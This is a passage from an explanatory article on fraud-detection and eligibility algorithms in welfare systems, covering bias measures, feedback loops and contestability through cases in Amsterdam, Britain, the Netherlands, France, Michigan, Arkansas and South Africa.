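The theorem rules out full equality on every measure at once, but a model that is far from that limit can improve on all of them. Lighthouse Reports goes further than the theorem when it writes that less bias on one measure will always mean more on another. Suppose better evidence lets the model in the table rightly flag 300 Dutch applicants instead of 209, and wrongly flag 150 non-Dutch applicants instead of 177. The gap in the false positive rate shrinks from 18 percentage points to 11, and the gap in the false discovery rate from 6 to less than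 2. The gaps in the other two measures and in the share of true cases missed also shrink.

The difference matters because a city that believes fixing one problem must always cause another has little reason to look for better evidence. Amsterdam, however, changed the weight it gave to its existing evidence rather than adding more, and that approach is much more likely to create a conflict between measures.

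### The reweighting and the live pilot

The city's data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among cases that had not, they did the opposite. This weakened the link between non-Western nationality and deserving investigation in the training data, so inputs that hinted at nationality were less useful for prediction.

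The correction worked on the measure the city had chosen, giving Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share. But the gap in their false discovery rates grew substantially. The model had also been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other applicants, and that difference grew too. The city did not look at parenthood in its own bias analysis. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that a correction for migrants as a whole might still leave migrant women worse off, or migrant women in certain postcodes, and that such effects would be hard to detect.

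The people whom the system could wrongly flag had objected too. Amsterdam's Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, met city staff three times from the autumn of 2021. Its criticism led the city to cut the number of inputs and drop age. In March 2022 the council still called for an end to the experiment, arguing that it was disproportionate because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council would ever have agreed, and put this down to its members' strong feelings about the benefit system.

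In internal tests the reweighted model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city wrote in the national algorithm register that the model chose cases better than staff did and treated groups more equally on almost every sensitive characteristic. In mid-2023 the city tried it on nearly 1,600 live applications, with real consequences.

The model now flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. The bias had also changed direction, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced staff screening during the pilot, which would have prevented a direct comparison on the same applications. But according to the Pulitzer Center account, a person also reviewed each application.

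The extra flags probably came from the threshold, which was too low for a population with far fewer bad applications than the training data. Raising it would have been easy. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and Lighthouse Reports does not claim to know the cause. Chance may have played some part, since the number of wrongly flagged people in each group was fairly small among 1,600 applications. The weights were also a correction for one set of past cases and may not have suited the people who applied two years later.

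De Koning's team wanted about 12 more months to refine the model. In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council he was stopping the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify a system with so much bias. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for a review by the consultancy Deloitte. Before the pilot, the city had hoped to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

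The bias tests found a problem, the pilot found another before the city committed itself, and the city stopped, so this case does not prove that responsible development fails. The weaker part of the process was the step from test data to live applicants. A correction that looked nearly perfect on old cases failed within months, and a city that had skipped the pilot, or had not measured errors by group during it, could not have known.

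### Why a low base rate swamps a model

To illustrate how much the share of bad applications matters, suppose the Dutch group's rates from the table held in a population where 7% of applications are wrong. The model would catch 44% of true cases and flag 26% of blameless people.

Of 1,000 applicants, 70 have submitted a wrong application, and the model flags about 31 of them. It also flags about 242 of the 930 who have done nothing wrong, so only about 11% of its flags are right. In the test sample, the model flagged wrong and correct applications at the same rates, but 60% of its flags were right because wrong applications were much more common. If the Participation Council's figure of 3% for wrong applications is closer to the truth than 7%, only about 5% of the flags are right.

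These are not results from the pilot. Nobody knows what share of applications was truly wrong, so the 7% here is a stand-in, taken from the share of people whom staff flagged. As with HMRC's flight records, a larger share of flags are wrong when real cases are rare.

The model would still do better than random selection in this example (11% against 7%), but flags that weak could hardly justify a surprise home visit.

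### The bias of human staff

When Amsterdam gave up Smart Check, it went back to caseworkers, although its own analysis had found that they were biased too, and more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that returning to the old process was also a decision, with its own biases. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times.

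The best argument for algorithms in the Amsterdam case is that the city could run the model on a year of old applications, count its errors by group, change it and run it again, which it can't do with a caseworker. The city learned about the caseworkers' bias only because it was collecting data for the model. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, was not surprised by either result and said the council had always considered the existing system discriminatory.

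Chen's question does have a reasonable answer. A model applies the same bias to every application in the city, whereas one caseworker's prejudice affects only that person's files and may be partly offset by colleagues' different prejudices. A model can also examine far more people than staff could, as Robodebt did. A higher standard makes sense where a model exposes more people to errors, but less sense where it replaces human screening one for one, as Amsterdam intended.

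Not selecting whom to check has drawbacks too. Until 2007 Amsterdam's policy was to visit every applicant's home, which treats all groups alike but intrudes on everyone. Britain once required a face-to-face meeting for every Universal Credit advance. *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) recounts that after Britain allowed online applications, it suspected 100,000 fraudulent claims worth between £98 million and £147 million in about 18 months.

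De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. Togo tried something close to this in 2020, when its government wanted to send cash to poor people during the pandemic but had no full social registry to identify them. In *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, Aiken, Bellue, Karlan and colleagues (2022) trained a model to estimate poverty from patterns of mobile phone use. The model wrongly excluded 4 to 21% fewer eligible people than the geographic methods the government was considering, but 9 to 35% more than methods based on a full social registry would have.

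The threshold formula also works for aid, with "act" now meaning "pay". Wrongly refusing a family can leave it without food, which is a much greater loss than the small sum the programme loses when it pays someone by mistake. The programme should therefore pay people even when it is quite unsure that they qualify, as far as its budget allows. This means a model for finding people in need can be fairly inaccurate and still do good, provided the alternative is worse, although it can't help people without a phone.

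### Britain's advances model

The Department for Work and Pensions checks its advances model for bias by measuring how often the model refers each group and how often those referrals are correct, meaning they end in a refusal. It published the results for the year to March 2025 as ratios to a comparison group.

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral is correct |
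|---|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model refers people aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and its referrals of the older group are correct only slightly more than half as often. The department accepts that the model works less well than it would expect for some age groups.

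Referrals by nationality show the conflict between fairness measures in practice. Referrals of non-UK nationals are right about as often as referrals of UK nationals, so the false discovery rates are nearly equal. But since the model refers non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often, they are roughly 2.3 times as likely to face a mistaken referral. Amsterdam reworked Smart Check because of a 30% gap on that measure. A flag in Amsterdam could end in a home visit, whereas an honest person whose advance DWP approves typically waits one extra day. Still, NAO's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* describes older claimants and non-UK nationals as over-referred and more likely to have to find extra evidence.

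As in Amsterdam, the gap does not come from an input for nationality. IMA (2026), a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in Britain, examined confidential details of the model and was satisfied that it does not use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor. The designers therefore did not tell the model to treat foreigners differently, but the department's own figures show that honest foreigners still face more checks.

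The department also judges these numbers too leniently. It treats a result as good when both ratios point the same way. Couples pass this test because the model refers them less often and is less often right when it does. But a referral of a couple is only about a quarter as likely to be right as a referral of a single person. If 20% of referred single claimants were committing fraud, only about 5% of referred couples would be. By the threshold formula, the department is acting on much weaker evidence against couples than against single people, and it should probably refer fewer couples.

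Age is the only legally protected characteristic that the department tested. Too few people answered its voluntary equality questions for it to test for race, sex or disability (its "reported illness" category is broader than the legal definition of disability). Amnesty International told Parliament that the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". The department concluded overall that there were minimal concerns about discrimination, though it said it would retrain the model to reduce the gaps for age and nationality.

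The benefits are also small, with directly measured savings of less than £1.7 million a year. When Trendall asked whether the savings exceeded the cost of the tool, the department did not say. In its letter to the committee, DWP argued that its wider controls had prevented much more fraud than the model caught directly. Outsiders can't easily check whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, because the department blacked out details in 17 fields of the model's public transparency record, saying they could help fraudsters.

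### A live test on Universal Credit reviews

The department is now trying machine learning on a much larger task, Targeted Case Reviews. The Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that these reviews check whether existing Universal Credit claims are correct, and can find underpayments as well as overpayments. According to Beyond the Vote's (2026) summary of a Public Accounts Committee report, 1.15 million reviews have saved £581 million since August 2022. That is about £505 per review, including those that found nothing. The department plans to spend £300 million to £400 million a year on the programme.

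In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI or machine learning models had referred for investigation since 2023, how many of those referrals the department had upheld, and the rates for each protected group. The department replied that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" and gave no rates, according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to help choose claims for review, with staff making every decision. Researchers warned that the model could disadvantage some claimants.

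The two statements are compatible, since a review is not formally a fraud investigation, but the distinction may not matter much to the claimant. Jamie Thunder of the anti-poverty charity Z2K told the Big Issue that the review team sometimes suspends people's Universal Credit, and that a suspension can last for months. An honest person whose payments are suspended loses far more than someone whose advance arrives a day late, so a threshold that suits the advances model would be much too low for reviews that can lead to suspension.

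## How decisions shape the data they learn from

A Targeted Case Review shows DWP whether a claim was correct, but DWP learns nothing about the claims it doesn't review. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the right answer is known only for cases that someone chose to check. If DWP trains a later model on the results, the training data will mostly cover the kinds of people the earlier model selected. This can start a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions shape the data behind its later decisions. Claimants can create another kind of loop, because they may change what they do once an agency starts acting on predictions about them.

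### Two groups with the same error rate

Suppose 10% of claims are wrong in each of two equally large groups. An agency can make 300 checks a year, and out of habit it does 200 in group A and 100 in group B. It finds 20 wrong claims in A and 10 in B. The table shows what happens if it then uses these counts to plan the next year's checks.

| | Checks in proportion to finds (A / B) | Finds (A / B) | All checks to the group with more finds (A / B) | Finds (A / B) |
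|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 200 / 100 | 20 / 10 | 200 / 100 | 20 / 10 |
| Year 2 | 200 / 100 | 20 / 10 | 300 / 0 | 30 / 0 |
| Year 3 | 200 / 100 | 20 / 10 | 300 / 0 | 30 / 0 |
| Total | 600 / 300 | 60 / 30 | 800 / 100 | 80 / 10 |

Under the first rule, the 2:1 split lasts forever, although nothing about the groups justifies it. Under the second, the agency soon has a record of 80 wrong claims in A and 10 in B, and it learns nothing new about B. Both results can occur without anyone being prejudiced after year 1.

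The agency could catch the mistake by dividing finds by checks, which gives 10% for both groups. But this works only if the agency checks some people in B and selects people the same way in both groups. If it checks A on tips from neighbours and B at random, the rates will differ even if the groups are the same. Rotterdam's training data mixed cases from tips, themed checks and random draws.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses such a loop mathematically as a random process. In the model, a jar holds a red ball for every crime on record in area A and a black ball for every crime on record in area B. Each day, an officer draws a ball, visits the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the jar.

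When both areas have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value whose distribution depends only on the starting counts (it is a beta distribution with those two counts as its parameters). If the jar starts with 20 red balls and 10 black ones, matching the finds in year 1, the long-run share of visits to A averages two-thirds and usually falls between 50% and 80%. More years of data do not move it towards the correct value of one-half.

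Unequal rates make things worse. If n_A and n_B are the numbers of balls and λ_A and λ_B the crime rates, the chance that the next ball added is red is:

n_A λ_A / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B)

With equal numbers of balls and crime rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, the chance that the next ball added is for A is about 48%. B gains balls slightly faster, so it gets more visits, and its lead grows. In the long run every visit goes to B. An officer who split the visits according to the true rates would go to B 52% of the time.

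Ensign and colleagues then simulated policing in two areas of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug crime. The simulated police should have gone to the first area 56.7% of the time, but they ended up going there all the time. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the error but didn't eliminate it, even under the generous assumption that residents of both areas report crime at the true rate.

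Ensign and colleagues' remedy is to discount finds from heavily checked places. If police go to one of two areas 90% of the time, the department drops from its data 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other area. In the benefits example, the agency would drop two-thirds of A's 20 finds and a third of B's 10, which leaves about seven in each group. When Ensign and colleagues filtered the inputs to PredPol, a commercial policing program, in the same way, its simulated predictions were still noisy but fluctuated around the correct ratio.

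The policing model needs changes before it can apply to benefits, because it counts only finds. Rotterdam's model also learned from investigations that found nothing, so extra checks on a group would not automatically have raised that group's score. The greater danger for such a model is misjudging the people it rarely picks. If it wrongly rates couples as low-risk, few couples get checked, and the mistake can go uncorrected for years. Discounting also fails if investigators search harder in one group than in the other, because it assumes that finds follow the true rates.

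### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In 2013 the Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare benefit, introduced a model that scored applications for the risk of error or fraud. Amnesty International, in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), found that the model used nationality as an input and gave people without Dutch nationality higher risk scores. A civil servant had to review each flagged application but received no explanation of the score. The model kept learning from experience without meaningful human oversight. Amnesty calls the result a "discriminatory loop", in which the model flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones.

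The likely mechanism resembles the second rule in the table. A reviewer who knows only that the computer rates a family as risky has a reason to keep looking until they find a problem, and childcare paperwork often contains one. That problem can then count as further evidence that similar families are risky. Amnesty adds that the authority had an incentive to recover as much money as it could, whether or not the accusations were true, because it needed to prove the system efficient. It is hard to say how much the learning contributed, because the designers had included nationality in the original model, and that alone would have produced a gap on the first day.

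The interpretation of the law, not the model, determined how much families had to repay. Until 2019, officials and the highest administrative court read the law to mean that a parent who could not document part of the childcare costs, or had not paid all of a required personal contribution, could lose the benefit for the entire year. In a hypothetical case, a parent who had received €10,000 and was €300 short on the contribution would owe the full €10,000.

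Officials also targeted families without using the model. In 2014 they treated suspicion of a childminding agency as grounds for stopping payments to more than 200 families who used it, much as Robodebt's department treated a discrepancy as proof of a debt.

The authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. Most had low incomes, and ethnic minorities suffered disproportionately. The authority suspended benefits while it investigated, and for years it did not answer parents who asked what they had done wrong. Amnesty describes families who fell into debt, lost jobs or faced eviction because they could not pay the rent or mortgage. Some marriages broke up. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. By then it had promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognized as a victim, but people with larger losses needed further assessments, which took years.

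If the model had not used nationality, it would have flagged foreigners less often, but the families it did flag would still have faced ruinous debts. If the law had required parents to repay only the amount they could not justify, most of those wrongly flagged would have owed far less. The law therefore probably caused more of the financial harm than the model did, while the model contributed more to the inequality in who suffered it.

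### When a prediction changes the people it is about

In the feedback loops described so far, the population stays the same and only the agency's picture of it becomes inaccurate. A prediction can also change what it predicts. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a disease forecast that leads to drastic public health measures. The disease then spreads less, so the forecast looks wrong in hindsight.

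*Performative Prediction* (2020) turned this idea into a mathematical framework. Let θ stand for a model and D(θ) for the population as it behaves once an agency uses that model. The model's performative risk is its average error on the population that results from its own use:

PR(θ) = average error of θ on D(θ)

A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of any model. A performatively stable model only needs to have the lowest error on D(θ), the data it produces, so an agency that retrains on those data gets the same model back.

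Suppose an agency predicts which claimants will fail to complete their claim, and sends a long form to those it expects to fail and a short form to the rest. Of those who get the long form, 70% fail, compared with 20% of those who get the short form. If a model predicts failure for everyone, everyone gets the long form and the model is right 70% of the time. If it predicts success for everyone, everyone gets the short form and it is right 80% of the time. Both models are stable because each fits the data it produces, but only the second is optimal, because it is right more often.

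The optimal model here is the one that predicts most accurately, and it may still be bad for claimants. If the long form were so difficult that 95 in 100 people failed, a model that predicts failure for everyone would be right 95% of the time. It would become optimal because it shuts nearly everyone out. An agency that cares about claimants therefore has to measure what happens to them separately.

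In practice, agencies are more likely to reach a stable model than an optimal one, because ordinary retraining leads to stability under certain conditions. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that stability is also easier to certify, although the people who deploy a model usually want the optimum. Agencies risk becoming complacent about a stable model because, as *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) roughly puts it, nobody can use the data that results from deploying the model to show that it isn't optimal.

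Retraining can even lead to the worst model available. Suppose an agency sets its level of help for claimants, h, anywhere from 0 to 1. Claimants use more help when more is available, with use u = 0.75h. The agency's net benefit is u × h − h²/2. Each year its staff assume that use will stay at last year's level and choose the h that maximizes net benefit, which is h = u. Starting from full help, they cut it to 0.75, then 0.56, then 0.42, and eventually to nothing. The net benefit falls from 0.25 to 0.14 to 0.08 and finally to zero. Each cut was the best choice if use stayed at the previous year's level, but keeping full help would have produced the highest net benefit. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives conditions under which retraining similarly ends at the model with the highest performative risk.

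### Claimants who withdraw or stop correcting errors

Fear can keep eligible people from claiming benefits. Some of the clearest evidence comes from immigration enforcement rather than fraud detection. In *Fear and the Safety Net*, Marcella Alsan and Crystal Yang studied an American programme that checked the immigration status of people arrested by local police. As the programme spread, Hispanic citizens became less likely to sign up for food stamps and subsidized health insurance, especially those living with non-citizens. The study shows that enforcement can deter people who are not its targets. But fear of deportation is stronger than fear of a benefit check, so the size of this effect is a poor guide to how much fraud models deter claims.

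When honest people stop claiming, they also distort the agency's data. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are wrong. If 200 honest people stop claiming, the share of wrong claims rises from 10% to 12.5%. An agency that knows only the percentage may conclude that cheating has increased and step up its checks, which could frighten off more honest people.

Other claimants stay but change what they report, like the jobseekers in the Dutch experiment who shifted towards formal applications. France has recently created a similar incentive. Its national family benefits fund, Cnaf, now fills in claimants' quarterly income declarations for two benefits with data from employers and other bodies, and claimants can correct the figures. Cnaf's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) describes a new risk model that gives a higher score to people who have corrected their income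 downwards at least twice, by more than €150 a month on average, if a specialist unit has not verified the corrections. Such corrections multiply the estimated odds of a substantial overpayment by 2.9, which would raise a household's estimated risk from 18% to about 39%.

The input makes statistical sense at present because corrections to pre-filled figures are rare and mostly mistaken, according to Cnaf's *Séance du comité d’éthique sur les usages des données* (2025). But according to the same minutes, the pre-filled figures are sometimes wrong, most often because information arrives late. Since Cnaf has published the model, claimants and advisers can now see that repeated corrections make a check more likely. Some people may decide to leave an error alone and accept a smaller benefit. The agency would then record fewer corrections and might overestimate the accuracy of the pre-filled data.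 The model has been in use only since January 2026, so it is too early to know whether this is happening.

### France's randomly chosen training data

In other respects the French model comes close to a textbook answer to selective labels. Cnaf picked 12,000 files at random, inspected them and trained the model on the results, so the data do not depend on whom an earlier model or a suspicious official had singled out. Cnaf's local offices pay benefits to 13.8 million households a month, and the model ranks these households by their risk of a long and substantial overpayment, defined as at least €600 in total over at least six months. Inspectors choose whom to check partly from this list.

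Cnaf also freezes the model for several years instead of updating it with the results of its own checks, expressly to avoid feedback loops. It left nationality, gender, address, and records of earlier checks and disputes out of the model. It also excluded most data on behaviour, such as phone calls and logins, so claimants do not get a higher score for calling with a question.

A frozen model becomes outdated. The previous model relied on data from October 2015 to March 2017 and stayed in use until the end of 2025, so its data did not reflect major reforms to in-work and housing benefits. The new model already has a similar weakness because its training data predate pre-filled declarations, and Cnaf had to estimate their effect. However, Cnaf inspects a new random sample of 6,000 files every year and could use these to retrain the model without restarting the feedback loop.

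In tests, the new model was better than the old one at finding substantial overpayments. But members of the ethics committee noticed that both models rank much the same kinds of people highly. Cnaf's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d’un groupe de travail du comité d’éthique* (2025) gives figures for single-parent families, 31% of which have a long and substantial overpayment, compared with 18% of all claimants. The first row of the table follows from the other figures.

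| Households | Share who are single-parent families |
|---|---|
| All claimants | about 16% |
| Those with a long, substantial overpayment | 27% |
| Top 5% of scores, new model with pre-filled income | 40% |
| Top 5% of scores, old model | 43% |
| Top 1% of scores, old model | 49% |

Random training data can't prevent this concentration, because it comes from the ranking. Single parents are 1.7 times as likely as the average claimant to have such an overpayment, but if an agency checks only the very highest scores, their share of the checks will be three times their normal share. This is a milder form of the "all checks to the group with more finds" rule, and it happens without feedback. Inspectors check nearly everyone in the top 1%, about 138,000 households, and far fewer people below that. Cnaf expects single parents to make up around half of the checks at that volume, and 40 to 43% if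 it checked five times as many households.

*Mémoire en observations* (2026), a court brief by the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net and its allies, lists other groups that Cnaf's own study found over-represented in the top 5%. They include unemployed people, households with incomes below the minimum wage and households with a member from outside the European Union. As with Smart Check, leaving nationality out of the model did not make the results equal by nationality. The brief also objects to inputs that Cnaf uses openly. For example, a high in-work benefit multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and an income of at least twice the minimum wage roughly halves them.

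Cnaf replies that these inputs reflect the rules of the benefits. Payments that depend on income go to people on low incomes, and people whose income changes from month to month have more to report and more chances to make mistakes. It points out that the model selects households with no income less often than a random draw would. According to the brief, Cnaf has told the court that its own study is not reliable enough to prove indirect discrimination.

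Single parents do have more overpayments, so comparing false discovery rates would be more informative than looking at their share of the top scores. But Cnaf's defence raises another problem. If complicated rules cause the errors, the model directs inspectors to the people the rules confuse most, and only 7% of the checks it prompted in 2024 led to a finding of fraud. A member of the ethics committee suggested comparing targeted checks with a campaign to prevent overpayments. Pre-filling, one way to prevent them, might help single parents more than any adjustment to the model.

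The dispute is before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. Fifteen organizations brought the case in October 2024 on grounds of data protection and discrimination. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF’s discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) reports that the Défenseur des droits, the French ombudsman, supported the discrimination claim in October 2025, and that ten more organizations joined in January 2026. The written phase was due to close at the end of that month, and the plaintiffs expected a hearing in the spring. They want the court to refer the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose answer would matter for similar models elsewhere. Because Cnaf replaced its model during the case, they have also asked the court to at least strike down its use from January 2026.

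### What random checks cost

Some of the model's opponents want to replace it with random selection. An amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, proposed that Cnaf choose people at random wherever it has no sign of fraud, without regard to their income, family situation or benefits. This would end the concentration on single parents, but Cnaf would find fewer overpayments with the same staff, and more honest people would be checked for each overpayment found.

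Adding a small random sample to targeted checks is much cheaper. Cnaf's random sample has 6,000 files, while its staff make about 2.5 million checks a year. Around 18% of the random files contain a substantial overpayment. If targeted checks found one 40% of the time (an invented figure), checking 6,000 random files instead would find about 1,300 fewer. Even at an average of €3,000 each, those would total about €4 million, compared with the €1.68 billion of errors, including underpayments, that Cnaf's checks uncovered in 2024.

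Random checks give the agency less precise estimates for smaller groups. The margin of error for a measured rate p in a random sample of n people is roughly 2 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For all claimants in one year's French sample, this is about 1 percentage point. For single parents, who make up about 940 of the files, it is 3 points. For a group that makes up 1% of claimants, it is 10 points, which is too wide to be of much use. To narrow the margin, the agency can pool several years of data, or check more people from small groups and give each of them less weight in the totals.

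Very small differences may not be worth pursuing. An agency would need around 15,000 random checks in each group to reliably tell an error rate of 10% from one of 11%, as in the policing example, so it would do better to treat the two groups alike.

Random checks also burden the people selected. About 4,900 of the 6,000 French households have no substantial overpayment, yet they must still find documents and answer questions to improve the statistics. That seems reasonable if the check is short and payments continue during it. It is much harder to defend if the agency suspends benefits first or treats silence as fraud. Treating silence as fraud would also distort the data by counting some honest people as frauds.

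## Whether a person can challenge the decision

An agency that treats silence as fraud assumes that its letter arrived and that the person understood it and could have answered. Whether these assumptions hold affects contestability, which is a person's practical ability to learn the reasons for a decision, dispute it and have it corrected before it causes serious harm. To contest a decision, a person needs notice of it, the reasons for it, access to the evidence, enough time to reply, a reviewer who can change the result, and continued payment in the meantime. The agency also needs to find everyone else affected by the same fault and correct their cases.

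An appeal system can look sound at each step and still protect few people. If each of the first six steps works for 80% of people, and failures at different steps are unrelated, only 26% get through all six (0.8⁶). The true share would probably be higher, because the same people tend to fail at several steps, for instance after moving house. An agency that examines only the quality of its hearings will not notice the people who never reach one.

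### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched an automated system called MiDAS in October 2013 and let it decide fraud cases by itself until August 2015. MiDAS compared employers' wage records with claimants' reports. Like Robodebt, it relied on averages. According to a federal opinion in the Caselaw Access Project, it spread a person's income over every week of a quarter, so truthful reports of no income in some weeks could look false.

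When the figures did not match, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a 2020 opinion from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a case brought by five claimants, describes what happened next. People who dealt with the agency online had 10 days to answer, and those who used paper had 14. If they missed the deadline, MiDAS recorded that they had intentionally misled the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers produced the same finding, even when the person also indicated that the false information was unintentional. The software could not assess intent, which separates fraud from a mistake.

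The form gave no facts about the accusation and no warning that silence would count as fraud. CSG, a consultancy working for the agency, had recommended including the employer's information and the possible penalties, but the agency left these out. After a finding, claimants received a notice that explained why the agency thought it had overpaid them, but not why it thought they had lied. Northern Express describes a woman named Martin who spent a year and a half clearing her name and learned the details of the claim against her only at the end.

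Many people did not see the notices in time. The agency posted them to online accounts that former claimants had little reason to check, or mailed them to old addresses. Patti Jo Cahoo stopped receiving benefits in June 2013, and the questionnaire appeared in her account in May 2014. She admitted she had deleted some of the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming. Kristen Mendyk had moved, and was responsible for keeping her address up to date. But her letters kept coming back undeliverable while the agency garnished her wages, so it evidently knew where she worked.

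Claimants had 30 days to appeal, and the notices did not mention that the agency could accept a late appeal for good cause. After the 30 days, MiDAS issued a demand for the money with interest and a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. In Cahoo's case, the penalty added $28,380 to a debt of $7,095. If people did not pay, MiDAS intercepted their tax refunds, and the agency could then take part of their wages. People who phoned the collections unit to ask about an appeal had to hang up and call another number, because the agency did not allow staff to transfer such calls.

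Even a prompt appeal did not always stop the collection. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the agency told Grant Bauserman in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He protested on time, but the hearing office sent his case back to the agency, which took his tax refund the following June. In September the agency declared its own findings "null and void", and it later returned the money.

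### The reviews and the lawsuits

Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed the agency's policy unit, testified that he had advised against the rules for finding fraud and that the agency did not follow his advice. The agency's director turned off the automatic findings in August 2015 after staff told her the system was finding fraud too often. According to a later opinion by the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the federal Department of Labor then told her that an automated system may not make such decisions. She replied that her staff had found no such limit in the regulations.

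The often-quoted 93% error rate comes from a partial review in which the state overturned 20,965 of 22,427 findings (Associated Press, 2017). The state finished a broader review in August 2017, for which SBAM, a Michigan business association, gives a breakdown.

| Who made the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| MiDAS, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
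| All | 62,784 | 70% |

These are error rates for findings of fraud, and some of the people cleared may still have been overpaid. Mendyk, for example, conceded that she had mistakenly reported a wrong amount. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that averaged quarterly wages accounted for 72% of the reversals in cases with staff involvement, when the agency had reviewed about half of those cases.

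The state agreed to the review to settle one federal lawsuit, and it refunded $20.8 million. Michigan also passed a law against basing fraud findings solely on discrepancies that a computer identifies. The seventh step worked here, but only after a lawsuit, and the people it helped had already lived with the accusation for years.

Claimants who wanted compensation had more trouble. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, allowed a claim that the agency had taken property without due process to proceed. Four years later, in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw), the same court granted two supervisors immunity. It reasoned that the four remaining plaintiffs had lost no ongoing benefits, and that the agency had sent them notices and offered several levels of appeal before it took anything. On paper, then, the plaintiffs had almost every step needed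 to contest a decision. The court did not decide whether the forms were adequate. It held only that no earlier case had clearly established that they were not.

Bauserman's class action did better, ending in a $20 million settlement in October 2022. Earlier that year, the Michigan Supreme Court had held that people can sue the state for damages when it violates their constitutional right to due process. A judge gave final approval to the settlement in January 2024, more than eight years after the suit began, according to Bridge Michigan (2024). The settlement covered only people whose money the state had seized on or after 9 March 2015, according to a news story in the AI Incident Database. This limit seems to follow from a requirement to act within six months of losing the money, which is hard for people who do not know why they lost it.

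### Arkansas's home-care hours

People in Arkansas knew at once when an algorithm cut their care, but nobody could tell them why. The state's Medicaid programme pays for carers who help disabled people wash, eat and get out of bed. Nurses used to decide how many hours each person needed, but in 2016 the state gave this decision to an algorithm that sorted people into groups by their answers in a long assessment. Colin Lecher's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (2018), an investigation in The Verge, describes Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy whose care fell from 56 hours a week to 32. The nurse who assessed her could not explain the cut.

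Lawyers from Legal Aid of Arkansas found out how the system worked by suing. Only about 60 of the items in the assessment affected the result, and a one-point difference on a few of them could change a person's care by dozens of hours a month. The lawsuit also revealed that the vendor had used a version of the software that did not account for diabetes properly, and had miscoded cerebral palsy, which produced incorrect results for hundreds of people and mostly lowered their hours.

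No client could have found the coding error by appealing. A client with cerebral palsy could have checked the nurse's record of the diagnosis and found it correct, because the mistake was in a later step that neither of them could see. A hearing officer who compared the assessment with the computer's output would also have found nothing wrong. Access to the evidence therefore has to include the rule that turns it into a result, at least for an expert acting on the person's behalf.

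The courts ruled on narrower grounds. A federal judge found in 2016 that the state's notices did not adequately explain the cuts. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against the algorithm, after evidence that clients had gone without food and remained in soiled clothes. A trial judge struck down the rule in 2018 because the department had not properly told the public that it was replacing nurses' judgement with an algorithm. None of these rulings set a standard for how accurate such a system must be. The state could adopt another algorithm if it followed the correct procedure, and it later adopted one.

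### South Africa's bank check

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month to adults under 60 with almost no income. People had to apply online, and the social security agency, SASSA, then checked their details against government databases and asked banks whether more than R624 had entered their accounts that month. If the two checks disagreed, the bank's answer prevailed. In *Institute for Economic Justice v Minister of Social Development* (2025), the High Court found that the bank check counted every deposit as income.

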